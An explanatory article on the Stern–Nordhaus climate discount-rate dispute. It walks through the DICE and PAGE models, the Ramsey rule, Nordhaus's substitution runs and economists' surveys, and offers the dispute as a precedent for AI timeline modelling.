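# The Stern–Nordhaus discount-rate dispute as a precedent for AI timeline models

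## The two climate recommendations and the models behind them

In the Stern–Nordhaus dispute, which was at its height between 2006 and 2008, economists argued over how fast the world should cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Nicholas Stern, a British economist then working at the UK Treasury, called for strong cuts at once. William Nordhaus of Yale University, who had worked on the problem since the 1970s, recommended modest cuts at first and much deeper ones later. They agreed on the basic science and on the need for a price on carbon. Both also used integrated assessment models (IAMs), computer models that combine an economy, its emissions, the climate and the resulting damage in one calculation. Economists could therefore put one side's numbers into the other side's model and see how much the recommendation changed.

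People who disagree about AI timelines (when AI will reach a stated level of capability) face a similar problem. Their forecasts can be decades apart and nobody can check them yet, so outsiders have trouble telling whether two forecasters disagree about a single number or about how the whole process works. Several researchers have built quantitative models of these timelines since 2020, and the climate dispute is an older, better documented case of the same exercise.

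### What Stern and Nordhaus recommended

In July 2005 Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked Stern to lead a review of the economics of climate change. Stern and a team of Treasury economists published it on 30 October 2006. They urged all countries to act together to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere between 450 and 550 parts per million of CO2-equivalent, a unit that converts each gas into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The level at the time was about 430, compared with 280 before industrialization. The team estimated that stabilizing between 500 and 550 would cost about 1% of world GDP a year, and judged that stabilizing at 450 would already be very difficult and costly. In June 2008 Stern raised the 1% estimate to 2%, saying that the climate was changing faster than he had expected.

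The team compared that cost with the loss from doing nothing, which they put at 5% or more, and at up to 20% or more once they counted a wider range of risks and impacts. Newspapers often reported these figures as shares of GDP. In *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change*, Chris Hope, whose model the Stern team used, and his co-authors described unchecked climate change more exactly as equivalent to a one-off, permanent loss of 5% to 20% of the world's average consumption per person, starting today. In the team's projections, the damage starts small and grows over two centuries, so they did not expect warming to make the world 5% poorer in 2007. They converted that rising path into one constant percentage, using a method whose result depends strongly on the discount rate.

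Nordhaus called his recommendation the "climate-policy ramp". Governments would start with a low carbon price and modest emission cuts, then increase both steadily, with the sharp cuts coming in the middle and later part of the century. A dollar spent on cutting emissions today cannot be invested in factories, research or schooling. He argued that as long as those investments earn a high return, later generations gain more by inheriting a richer economy and making more of the cuts themselves, with better technology. As warming proceeds and each further degree does more damage, emission cuts become the better investment, and the carbon price should rise accordingly.

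The ramp still requires polluters to pay from the start. Business Standard's obituary of Nordhaus summarized his view as being that the world burns too much fossil fuel unless they do. In 2017 he put the optimal tax at $30 per ton of CO2, but conceded that the right figure could be anywhere from $6 to $93. Economists in the 2000s often quoted the tax per ton of carbon instead. Burning one ton of carbon produces 3.67 tons of CO2, so $30 per ton of CO2 is the same tax as $110 per ton of carbon.

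Nordhaus won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, shared with Paul Romer, for bringing climate change into long-run macroeconomics. He died on 30 October 2026, aged 85, twenty years to the day after Stern's team published its review. The Hungarian news site Origo reported that Yale had announced his death (*Meghalt a Nobel-díjas közgazdász*, 2026).

### One pass through an integrated assessment model

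Nordhaus's model, DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy), is small and public, which is why so many of his critics could rerun it. Simon Dietz, a member of the Stern team, produced the team's damage estimates with Hope's model, PAGE. The two models differ in many details but follow the same chain of steps.

The chain starts with output. From the size of the population, the stock of capital and the level of technology, the model computes how much the world economy produces in a period. People consume part of that output and invest the rest, and the investment becomes part of the next period's capital. (PAGE takes its path of economic growth as given, where DICE computes it.)

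The model calculates emissions by multiplying output by carbon intensity, the tons emitted per dollar of production, and then subtracting the share that policy has eliminated. Each additional reduction costs more than the last.

A ton of CO2 emitted this year does most of its harm decades from now, because part of it stays in the air and traps heat for centuries, and the oceans delay surface warming by absorbing much of that heat.

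The next link turns degrees into economic loss. Economists call it the damage function. As Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* explains in describing a public climate simulator, temperature here stands in for many separate effects, among them shifting rainfall and disease, and modellers usually express the total as a fraction of yearly income that increases with warming since preindustrial times. A generic version is

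D(T) = a × T^γ

where T is warming in degrees, D is the fraction of output lost, a fixes the loss at one degree, and γ, the damage exponent, governs how quickly the loss climbs after that. In DICE γ is 2.

Damage estimates for severe warming depend heavily on γ. Suppose two economists agree that 3°C of warming would cost 2.5% of output, but one believes γ is 2 and the other believes it is 3. At 6°C, the first expects a loss of 10% and the second a loss of 20%. At 1.5°C, they expect about 0.6% and 0.3%, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from ordinary fluctuations in the world economy. Experience of mild warming therefore does little to settle which of them is right about severe warming, where their advice would differ most.

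Damage reduces output, which leaves less to consume and invest. The model repeats these steps for every period over a century or more to produce a path of consumption. The final step is to value that path, discounting later consumption, and derive a carbon price.

To price carbon, a modeller compares two runs that are identical except that the second includes one more ton of emissions in the starting year. The extra ton slightly raises every later temperature and slightly lowers every later output. The modeller discounts these losses to the present and adds them up to get the social cost of carbon. DICE also searches for the emissions path with the highest discounted welfare. On that path, the cost of eliminating one more ton equals the present value of the damage it would do, and that amount is the model's recommended carbon price.

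PAGE takes an emissions path from the user instead of searching for one. It then estimates the damage many times, each time with a new random draw of its uncertain inputs, such as how strongly the climate responds to CO2. The Stern team could therefore average over a range of outcomes, including bad ones. The standard DICE run uses a single best guess for each input.

### The Ramsey rule and what a century does to $100

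Since most of the harm from a ton comes late, the answer depends heavily on how much a late loss counts. Both camps used a formula for total welfare that, leaving out changes in population, looks like this:

W = sum over all years t of e^(−ρt) × U(c_t)

Here c_t is consumption per person in year t, and U is the welfare it yields. ρ is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less only because it comes later. The welfare of someone living a century from now counts for 90% as much as ours at Stern's value of 0.1% a year, and 22% as much at Nordhaus's 1.5%.

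A second number, the elasticity of marginal utility, η, sits inside U. It measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. With η = 1, Stern's choice, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. With η = 2, the value Nordhaus used in the 2007 version of DICE, it is worth a quarter as much. (The same η also fixes how heavily the formula weighs risk and inequality, which becomes important once a model contains some very bad outcomes.)

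These two numbers, together with g, the growth rate of consumption per person, determine the rate at which to discount future goods. One more dollar of consumption in year t adds e^(−ρt) × c_t^(−η) to welfare. If consumption grows at the rate g, the second factor shrinks at the rate ηg, so the whole expression shrinks at the rate ρ + ηg. Economists call this result the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked on the theory of saving in the 1920s:

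r = ρ + ηg

The consumption discount rate, r, has two sources, impatience and the expectation that future people will be richer and so will value an extra dollar less.

For Stern, with growth of 1.3% a year, the sum is 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. For Nordhaus it is 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%, where 2% is roughly the growth of the early decades in DICE-2007. Stern defended his low ρ on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus chose his values so that the model would reproduce the returns that investors actually earn. With continuous discounting, $100 of damage t years away is worth $100 × e^(−rt) today:

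| Years until the damage | Value today at 1.4% | Value today at 5.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $87 | $58 | 1.5 |
| 50 | $50 | $6.39 | 8 |
| 100 | $25 | $0.41 | 60 |
| 200 | $6.08 | less than a cent | about 3,600 |

The choice of discount rate makes only a moderate difference over the next decade, but it can matter more than nearly everything else in the calculation when a problem's costs arrive over centuries.

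The last two rows exaggerate the gap somewhat. Growth per person slows in DICE, and by the Ramsey rule the discount rate falls with it, so 5.5% is about right for the first decades but too high for the later ones. If the rate averaged 4% over the century, the 41 cents would become $1.83, which is still less than a tenth of the value at Stern's rate.

Much of the public argument was about ρ, the number with the obvious moral content, but ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. The other 2.7 come from η and g, and there is no unique way to divide those points between them because the rule multiplies η by g. Starting from Stern's values, changing η first and then g attributes 1.3 points to η and 1.4 to g. Changing g first attributes 0.7 to g and 2.0 to η. Both divisions are valid. When inputs interact, the share of a disagreement attributed to each one depends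 partly on the order in which an analyst changes them.

Stern's headline loss of 5% to 20% also depends on the discount rate. To express a rising path of damage as a single percentage, the team used the balanced growth equivalent, a measure Stern had developed with the economist James Mirrlees in 1972. It converts the projected path into the constant loss, starting today, that would reduce welfare by the same amount. In an invented example, a world loses nothing for a hundred years and then loses 10% of its consumption forever. With Stern's ρ and η, that future is as bad as losing 9.1% from today onward. Raising ρ alone to 1.5% reduces the equivalent loss to 2.3%, although the physical damage is the same. Differences between Stern's headline figure and other estimates of climate damage may therefore largely reflect different discount rates.

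### Localizing a disagreement

Localizing a disagreement means tracing a difference in conclusions to particular inputs or equations of a shared model. The main tool is the substitution run, in which one side's model is run with the other side's values for chosen inputs. For example, an economist might replace Nordhaus's ρ and η in DICE with Stern's, keep everything else the same, and see what carbon price results. When Nordhaus did roughly this, the near-term price rose about tenfold.

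Such a result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, within DICE, the difference in discounting is large enough to account for most of the gap between the two recommendations. It does not show whether some other change would have moved the price just as far. Nor does it establish Stern's own reasons, since he could hold his view on several grounds and might still recommend fast cuts after conceding the point about discounting.

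The kind of assumption also affects what a substitution run can show. A parameter is a number that the user can change without changing the equations. In DICE, ρ, η, γ and the amount of warming caused by a doubling of CO2 are all parameters. A structural assumption is a choice about which equations the model contains. The standard version of DICE subtracts climate damage from output in the year the damage occurs. A modeller could instead let warming destroy capital or slow productivity growth, so that one bad decade would leave every later one poorer. Another structural assumption is that extra consumption can make up for lost forests or species, and changing ρ cannot show what happens if that is false.

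A modeller can often turn a structural choice into a parameter by writing a larger model. For instance, an equation might include a term for damage to growth, with a coefficient that one economist sets to zero and another does not. Until someone thinks of the term and adds it, two economists who agree on every number in DICE may still disagree about the climate, and substituting parameter values in that model will not reveal the disagreement.

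## Nordhaus's three runs of DICE

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, tried to find out why the Stern Review's advice differed so much from that of earlier studies. He finished the paper eighteen days after the Review came out, and complained that the Review's detailed results were "virtually impossible for mortals outside the group that did the modeling" to understand. To check them, an outsider would have had to examine every economic and scientific judgement in PAGE, the Stern team's model. Hope and Newbery (2007) point out in *Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon* that Hope had published PAGE's equations and default values. But the model runs a thousand times, drawing about 30 inputs at random each time, and the Stern team had updated its climate science.

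Nordhaus used his own model, DICE, as a stand-in for the Stern Review's model. DICE was small, and he had posted its documentation and program code on his website. He could change a couple of numbers, rerun it and see how the carbon price changed, and anyone who doubted the result could do the same. The drawback is that DICE is not a copy of the Stern Review's model, although Nordhaus held that the two had the same analytical structure.

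The better-known version of the exercise, in Nordhaus's 2007 review of the Stern Review for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, consists of three runs of an updated DICE. The real return on capital in the table is what an extra dollar of ordinary investment earns per year after inflation.

| Run | ρ | η | Real return on capital | Carbon price in 2015, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nordhaus's values | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $35 |
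| 2. Stern's values | 0.1% | 1 | 2.0% | $360 |
| 3. Stern's ρ, with η refitted | 0.1% | 3 | 5.6% | $36 |

Per ton of CO2, the three prices are about $10, $98 and $10.

Run 1 is the climate-policy ramp, with an emissions cut of 14% in 2015. In the 2006 version, the price rose from $17 per ton of carbon in 2005 to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100, while the emissions cut rose from 6% to 14% and then 25%. Modeled warming over the century was still about 1.8°C.

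For run 2, Nordhaus used Stern's ρ and η and kept the rest of DICE unchanged, including its climate equations, damage function and costs of cutting emissions. The carbon price rose tenfold, and the emissions cut in 2015 rose from 14% to 53%. These larger early cuts left little of the gradual policy ramp.

In run 3, Nordhaus kept Stern's ρ of 0.1% and raised η to 3, and the carbon price dropped back to $36, practically the same as in run 1. Yet the welfare of someone living a century from now counts about four times as much in run 3 as in run 1. This rules out the natural reading of the first two runs, that Stern's concern for future generations produced the high price.

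### The return on capital

Runs 1 and 3 agree because they imply the same return on capital. DICE works out how much people save as well as how much they emit. On the path with the highest welfare, people go on investing until the return on one more dollar has fallen to the consumption discount rate, r = ρ + ηg. Choosing ρ and η therefore also fixes the return, and the three returns in the table fit the Ramsey rule with growth of just under 2% a year:

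- run 1: 1.5% + 2 × 2.0% = 5.5%
- run 2: 0.1% + 1 × 1.9% = 2.0%
- run 3: 0.1% + 3 × 1.8% = 5.6% (with rounding)

This is the return that emission cuts have to exceed, and far more of them can exceed 2% a year than 5.5%. The carbon price depends mainly on this return, whether the return comes from impatience or from a strong preference for helping the poorer, earlier generation.

Suppose an economist accepts that the model should reproduce the returns seen in markets. (Whether it should is a separate argument, and Stern's side rejected the premise.) Growth and the return are then given by the data, and the Ramsey rule leaves one free choice instead of two:

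ρ = r − ηg

Nordhaus illustrated this with a return of 5% and growth of 2%. At those rates, η = 1 requires ρ = 3%, and ρ = 0 requires η = 2.5. Stern's values, ρ = 0.1% and η = 1, are inconsistent with those rates.

Ethics played little part in the original choice of ρ for DICE. When Nordhaus built the model in the early 1990s, he set η at 1 because the available software could not solve it with other values. He then needed a ρ of 3% to match observed saving and returns. By 2006 better software let him try other pairs, and he found that a ρ of 0.1% fitted the data about as well if η was 2.25. In that version, run 3 gave a price of $19.55 per ton of carbon, compared with $17.12 in run 1.

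Many economists nonetheless singled out ρ, the pure rate of time preference. The Australian economist John Quiggin, for example, wrote in *Sensitivity analysis* (2006) that varying the Review's parameters quickly identifies ρ as the crucial one. That is fair when η stays at 1, as it did in most of the Review. If η can also vary, a near-zero ρ is compatible with almost any carbon price in the disputed range.

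Two pairs that give the same return today can give different returns later. Runs 1 and 3 imply the same discount rate only when growth per person is 1.4% a year. Run 3 discounts more heavily when growth is faster and less heavily when it is slower. Since growth per person slows in DICE, run 3 eventually gives distant damage somewhat more weight, which may be why its price is a dollar higher even though its early return is also higher. The difference hardly matters here, but it would matter in a model with a real chance that growth stops.

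Nordhaus also insisted on the fit because, in the 2006 version of run 2, the world's net saving rate almost doubled. People would have had to cut their current consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year, mostly to invest for descendants whom the Review projected to be far richer. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, replied for the Stern team that such results are very sensitive to the structure of the model and depend heavily on assuming no technical progress. This reply works against simple textbook growth models but is less convincing against DICE, which includes technical change and still produced the jump in saving.

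### Separating ρ from η

Run 2 changes both ρ and η, so it doesn't show how much of the tenfold rise is due to each. Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, discounting and climate policy*, reports a later DICE experiment in which Nordhaus lowered ρ from 1.5% to 0.1% and kept η at its usual value. The optimal tax rose from $42 to $102 per ton of carbon, a factor of 2.4. If lowering ρ has the same proportional effect in the 2007 runs, then lowering η from 2 to 1 after that accounts for the remaining factor of about 4.

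In the 2006 version η was already 1, so run 2 changed only ρ, replacing a rate that started at 3% with one of 0.1%. This time the price rose ninefold, from $17 to $159. The starting ρ was higher than in Karp's example, and the lower η also gave ρ more influence, because less discounting remained once ρ was near zero. Nordhaus remarked that results become extremely sensitive to any change in the inputs when the discount rate is close to zero.

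That $159 was only about half the Review's figure, which Nordhaus gave as $311. He wrote in a footnote that he could not identify the reasons for the discrepancy, since the models differed. A year later, run 2 gave $360 with the same values for ρ and η, slightly more than the Review's figure. Part of the increase comes from pricing a ton emitted in 2015 instead of 2005, because the price rises over time. The rest must come from Nordhaus's revisions to other parts of DICE. The close match in the published article, which did much to persuade readers that discounting explained everything, thus depended on which version of DICE he used.

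### The wrinkle

To show what Stern's values imply, Nordhaus asked readers to imagine that scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that does no harm until 2200 and then lowers each year's consumption by 0.1%, forever. According to the 2007 article, Stern's ρ and η would justify a one-time payment today of up to 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it.

The figure is easy to check. With η = 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so a loss of 0.1% costs 0.001 units of welfare in any year, however rich people are by then. Adding up these losses from 2200 onward, 193 years after the article, with ρ at 0.1%, gives

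0.001 × e^(−0.001 × 193) / 0.001 = 0.82

Giving up a share s of this year's consumption lowers log utility by −ln(1 − s), which is 0.82 when s is 0.56. The answer is large because the calculation divides by ρ. When ρ is 0.1% a year, a permanent loss counts as much as a thousand years of undiscounted losses, and the two-century delay removes less than a fifth of that.

In the Review's projections, as Nordhaus converted them, consumption per person grows from $7,600 to $94,000 a year by 2200. People living on $7,600 would each give up around $4,300 to spare people living on $94,000 a loss of $94 a year. Nordhaus found this absurd. He also worried about how this reasoning would affect decisions under uncertainty, since even a small chance of such a loss centuries away would justify a large payment, and every revision of that chance would change the payment. Moving the start of the damage from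 2200 to 2400 would make little difference.

Again a low ρ is not enough to get the result. The loss is a fixed share of consumption, so it grows at the rate g, while the Ramsey rule discounts it at ρ + ηg. The net rate is

ρ + (η − 1)g

With Stern's η of 1, growth cancels out of the net discount rate, leaving only 0.1%. At the Review's growth rate of 1.3%, the net rate is 2.8% with run 1's values and 2.7% with run 3's, even though run 3 uses Stern's ρ. At either of these rates, the wrinkle is worth about 0.02% of one year's consumption. Damage in DICE is also a share of output, so the same cancellation helps explain why the carbon price rose so steeply in run 2.

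The example is artificial, but the far future carried a similar weight in the Review's actual estimates. PAGE's projections stop in 2200, and the Stern team assumed that the percentage loss reached by then would continue. Hope and Newbery cite the economist Gary Yohe's calculation that 55% of the present value of the damage falls after 2200 when ρ is 0.1%, compared with 19% when ρ is 1% and 8% when it is 2%. Dietz and colleagues conceded that with their values the sum of future welfare only just converges to a finite number, which puts a strong weight on late damage. They added that many people might think this appropriate and others might not.

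### Hope's runs of PAGE

Nordhaus had put Stern's values into his own model. Hope had already done the reverse, putting more conventional values into PAGE, the model Stern used. His default version drew ρ from between 1% and 3% and η from between 0.5 and 1.5, and its mean social cost of carbon was $43 per ton of carbon. With ρ fixed at 0.1%, the mean was $364 in the draft that Nordhaus cited and $365 in *The social cost of carbon* (Hope 2006).

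Hope's test is in one way cleaner than run 2, because he changed only ρ and left η centred on 1. Hope and Newbery repeated the exercise and got $330, close to the Review's $312. They attributed the difference between the Review's figure and their own lower estimates almost entirely to ρ. Nordhaus also cited calculations by Sergey Mityakov in which the result varied by a factor of 8 to 16 depending on the discounting assumptions. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) later concluded, in *The Stern Review on Climate Change*, that the Review's case for early cuts fails once its parameters are set to values that are standard in economics.

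The closeness of $35 to $43, and of $360 to $365, is partly luck. Hope priced a ton emitted in 2001, and Nordhaus one emitted in 2015. Hope's default consumption discount rate also averaged 3.5%, well below the 5.5% in run 1, so PAGE and DICE would have agreed less closely at a common rate. In both models, though, replacing fairly conventional discounting with Stern's multiplied the price by roughly eight to ten.

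No other single change that Hope and Newbery report had as large an effect. Two newer estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from doubling the CO2 in the air, raised the $43 figure to $68 and $90. But when Hope and Newbery ranked PAGE's inputs by influence on the result, climate sensitivity came first and ρ second. The findings are compatible because they varied ρ only between 1% and 3% for the ranking. An input's measured influence depends on the range of values the modeller considers reasonable, and the economists disagreed about that range for ρ.

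### A sufficient explanation and an only explanation

Stern's ρ and η are enough to produce a carbon price as high as the Review's in DICE when everything else stays as Nordhaus set it in 2007. Hope's runs support a similar conclusion for PAGE. Neither set of runs shows that only a change in discounting could produce such a price.

Nordhaus's three runs do not test whether assumptions other than the discount rate could bring the price near $350, because none of them changes the damage function, the climate equations or the treatment of catastrophe. To rule that out, he would have had to hold the return on capital at 5.5%, vary all three across every defensible value, and find that the price never came near $350. He knew that the two sides differed on these assumptions. In the 2006 paper he listed several that "tilt up the damage curve" in the Review, among them high damage estimates, a more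 sensitive climate and catastrophic risks, but he set them aside because he judged discounting to be the major point.

Nordhaus also wrote that the Review's conclusions about extreme immediate action would "not survive" a switch to discounting consistent with the market. The runs of PAGE support this claim if it refers to the Review as published, with all its other assumptions kept. No run in either exercise supports the broader reading, that nobody who discounts at market rates could reach Stern's conclusions.

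This result is also limited to DICE, because the effect of the discount rate varies a good deal between models. In one of Karp's examples, people will lose 100 units of welfare a year, starting in exactly 200 years. To prevent this, they would give up 13.5 units a year from now on if ρ is 1%, and 0.25 if ρ is 3%, a ratio of 55. In his other example, the loss is equally likely to begin in any year, with an average wait of 200 years. They would then give up 33.3 units a year at the lower rate and 14.3 at the higher, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio is smaller because the loss could begin next year, which gives even people who discount heavily a reason to act.

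Karp also found that the discount rate had weak effects in fuller climate models. He and Tomoki Fujii built one to match the size of the costs and damages in the Stern Review. Lowering the discount rate from 5.6% to about 1.3% raised society's eventual spending on avoiding climate change by only about 35%, from 0.62% to 0.84% of world output. In that model the first small amounts of spending prevent most of the damage, so they are worthwhile even to people who discount heavily. A similar fall in the discount rate nearly quadrupled the emissions cut in DICE, though the comparison is imperfect because run 2 concerns the near-term cut and Karp's figure is for long-run spending. An economist who had tested only Karp and Fujii's model would have looked for another source of the dispute.

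## Attempts to settle the discount rate

Economists learned from runs of DICE and PAGE which numbers to argue about, but not which values were right. Rutherford (2025), in *Discounting in Integrated Assessment of Climate Policy*, traces the argument over those values to 1992, when the American economist William Cline set ρ at zero and arrived at a discount rate of 1% to 2%. Nordhaus objected that this was philosophically satisfying but inconsistent with how much societies save and invest. Fourteen years later he made much the same objection to Stern.

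Economists call the two positions prescriptive and descriptive. A prescriptive economist chooses ρ and η on ethical grounds, forecasts growth, and accepts whatever r the Ramsey rule gives. A descriptive economist starts from observed returns and growth and works back to a ρ that fits them.

### Ethics or market returns

Stern's case starts from the premise that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. His team gave the example of a grandparent who discounts welfare at 1.5% a year. In the account given by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the grandparent would have to tell a grandchild living 50 years later that the grandchild's consumption counts for less than half as much, only because it comes later. The best reply denies that morality requires such impartiality. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn pointed out in 2007 that parents put their own children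 ahead of strangers and nations put citizens ahead of foreigners. They argued that giving less weight to more distant descendants need not be unethical either. This argument is more persuasive about whom we should help than about whom we may harm, so it is weaker when applied to emissions, which harm future people.

The second premise is that the risk of extinction is the only good reason for a positive ρ, which then reduces the weight of future welfare by the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy it. A risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity a 9.5% chance of dying out within a century. Critics objected mainly to the consequences of setting ρ so low. In the 1960s Tjalling Koopmans and others found that a ρ of zero can require people to postpone all consumption for the sake of later generations, if the return on investment is positive and the future is infinite. Kenneth Arrow was persuaded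 and argued for a positive ρ. Defenders of a zero ρ answer that the result depends on assuming an infinite future.

Nordhaus argues first from opportunity cost. In the Cato Institute's example, governments can spend $10 trillion today to prevent $100 trillion of damage in a hundred years. If they invest the money at 3% instead, it grows to more than $190 trillion, enough to cover the damage with $90 trillion left over. At 2% it grows to only about $70 trillion, so preventing the damage is the better investment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, replied in 2014 that no safe asset lasts as long as climate damage does, so nobody can be sure of making this trade. Generations in between could also spend the fund. The opportunity cost is still real because richer societies pass capital on, but the people who suffer the damage may not be the ones who inherit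 it.

Descriptive economists also hold that market rates show how much people care about the future, and that economists should not substitute their own values. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, accused Stern and Cline of making "philosopher-king" judgements. But people who save for retirement are weighing two periods of their own lives, which tells us little about how they would weigh the interests of strangers born in 2150. Markets also leave out future people, who would presumably want a lower rate, and give little weight to today's poor, who need money now and would want a higher one. Correcting for both could move the rate in either direction.

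### Dasgupta's saving objection

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) objected on ethical grounds to Stern's setting η at 1, arguing that this shows little concern for equality between people. At that value, losing 1% of income is equally bad for a poor generation and a rich one, which implies that a poor generation should make large sacrifices for descendants who will be much better off.

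To show how large, he worked out what the present generation ought to save. Econlib (2006), an economics website, quotes his answer: with ρ at 0.1%, η at 1 and a return of 4%, it should save 97.5% of GDP. Weitzman gives a formula that reproduces the figure. Suppose all income comes from wealth that earns r, and people save a share s of it. Their wealth and consumption then grow at the rate g = sr. Putting that into the Ramsey rule gives r = ρ + ηsr, and so

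s = (r − ρ) / (ηr) = (4 − 0.1) / (1 × 4) = 97.5%

Raising ρ to 1.5% only lowers the implied savings rate to 62.5%. Keeping ρ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 lowers it to 49%, and raising η to 3 lowers it to about 33%. Someone who cares equally about all generations can therefore avoid much of the problem by caring more about inequality between them.

Smith's *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* distinguishes Weitzman's descriptive version of the objection from Dasgupta's normative one. Weitzman argued that people do not behave as if they held Stern's values. Stern could accept that, since he had never offered his values as a description of behaviour. Dasgupta's version is harder for him to dismiss because it holds that people *ought* not to save as much as those values imply.

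The Stern team replied to Nordhaus that such results assume no technical progress. That reply applies fully here, because in the formula above consumption grows only if people save. If technology raises incomes anyway, later generations become richer without that saving. The effect can be roughly estimated with a standard growth model in which 30% of output goes to the owners of capital and technology raises incomes by 1.3% a year, ignoring depreciation and population growth. With Stern's values, the return eventually settles at 1.4%, and people save 0.3 × 1.3 / 1.4, or 28% of output.

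That is far below 97.5%, so the reply answers the most extreme version of the objection. But the same model gives a saving rate of about 10% when the return is 4%, and Stern's values still imply nearly three times that rate.

Rutherford recalls Alan Manne's verdict that models with very low discount rates "fail to pass the laugh test", and proposes using two rates in one model. Households decide how much to save using a rate consistent with markets, while the government chooses emission cuts using an ethical rate. This keeps saving at a believable level, but the model's user must still decide how low the ethical rate should be and explain why a government should accept a lower return on emission cuts than it could earn elsewhere.

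### Averaging two discount rates

Weitzman found Stern's ρ and η unconvincing, but he thought Stern's discount rate might be close to right for a different reason. Suppose the correct rate for the next century is equally likely to be Stern's 1.4% or the 6% that Weitzman took as typical of the critics. Weitzman argued that we should average the present values that the two rates produce, rather than the rates themselves, which average 3.7%.

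For $100 of damage a century away, those values are $24.66 at 1.4% and $0.25 at 6%. Their average is $12.45, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.1%. Discounting at 3.7% would have given only $2.47. In general, if rate r_i has probability p_i, the effective rate for a date t years away is

r(t) = −ln(sum of p_i × e^(−r_i t)) / t

In this example the effective discount rate is 3.4% for damage ten years away, 2.6% at fifty years and 1.7% at two hundred, and it keeps falling towards 1.4%. At long horizons, nearly all of the expected value comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct. Even someone who is 90% sure that 6% is correct should discount damage a century away at about 3.6%.

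Weitzman used the same averaging to question which market return a descriptive economist should pick. Short-term US government bills had returned about 1% a year after inflation, and shares about 7%. In his model, the return on shares is the right rate if the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall with the economy, and the return on bills is right if the two are unrelated. DICE and PAGE assume the first case, because they subtract damage as a share of output. Weitzman doubted this assumption because much of the damage will fall on farming, coasts and natural landscapes, and he saw no reason why that should closely track progress in computing or medicine. If the correlation is one half, the averaging gives an effective rate of 1.7% a century ahead.

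He did not claim that one half was correct, but his example shows that an economist could take the descriptive approach, use only market data, and still arrive near Stern's rate because of a judgement about the kind of damage warming does. Substituting ρ and η in DICE would not reveal this disagreement.

The averaging argument has an important limit when used to combine expert opinions. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) note that the right way to weight experts' answers depends on whether they disagree about values or are uncertain about forecasts. Two economists who forecast different returns can both assign probabilities to the possible returns, but if they disagree about whether future welfare counts as much as present welfare, it is much less clear what the probabilities would refer to.

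### What economists recommend

Drupp and colleagues also surveyed specialists. In 2014 they emailed a short questionnaire to all 627 economists they identified as having published on discounting in leading journals since 2000. They asked what rate a government should use for a global public project with effects more than a century ahead, and separately for ρ, η, growth and the risk-free interest rate. They received numerical answers from 185 economists.

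| Quantity | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1.10% | 0.5% | 0 to 8% |
| η | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth per person | 1.70% | 1.6% | −2 to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.38% | 2% | 0 to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 0 to 10% |

The recommended rates ranged widely, but Drupp and colleagues also asked each economist for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. A rate of 2% fell within that range for 77% of them, more than any other rate. Of the economists, 58% accepted Stern's 1.4% and 31% accepted 4.5%, a long-run rate that Nordhaus used in 2008.

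Of the economists surveyed, 92% accepted at least one rate between 1% and 3%, but that range still allows large disagreement. The present value of $100 of damage a century away is $37 at 1% and $5 at 3%, so two economists' valuations of the same damage could differ by a factor of seven. The survey question also concerned payoffs already adjusted for risk, whereas Nordhaus's 5.5% matched the return on ordinary capital, which includes a reward for bearing risk. An economist could therefore recommend 2% in the survey and still want a higher rate for a risky project.

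Most respondents did not get their rate from the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues combined each economist's own ρ, η and g, the average result was 3.48%, more than a percentage point above the average recommendation. Only 36 people recommended the rate that their own inputs implied. In comments, many said they had recommended a lower rate because growth was uncertain or because nature would become scarcer relative to other goods. Eighty percent thought both ethics and markets should count, although the standard debate is framed as a choice between them.

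An earlier survey by Weitzman, published in 2001, drew answers from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%. The newer figures are not good evidence that opinion had converged, because Weitzman had asked a different question of a much broader group of more than 2,000 economists. Official practice did not converge on 2%. The British, French and US governments all recommended higher long-run rates at the time, and US regulators later moved between 2% and 7%.

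### The survey values in DICE

In 2020 Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, put the surveyed values of ρ and η into a version of DICE that they had also updated in other ways. With Nordhaus's inputs, the 2016 version of the model recommended letting the world warm by 3.5°C by 2100. The updated one recommended 1.4°C. They made the changes one after another:

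| Version of DICE | Recommended warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus's 2016 version | 3.5°C |
| with a newer carbon cycle and temperature model | just under 3°C |
| with a higher damage estimate as well | 2.2°C |
| with lower emissions of other greenhouse gases, earlier removal of CO2 from the air, and limits on the speed of cuts | 2.0°C |
| with the economists' median ρ and η (0.5% and 1) | 1.4°C |

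In this order, the other updates account for 1.5 of the 2.1 degrees and discounting for 0.6. The largest of the other updates was to the damage estimate, which raised the loss at 3°C of warming from 2.1% to 6.7% of world output. Changing discounting first, in the original DICE, lowers the recommended warming by 1.1 degrees. Discounting therefore accounts for about 30% to 50% of the change in temperature, depending on the order.

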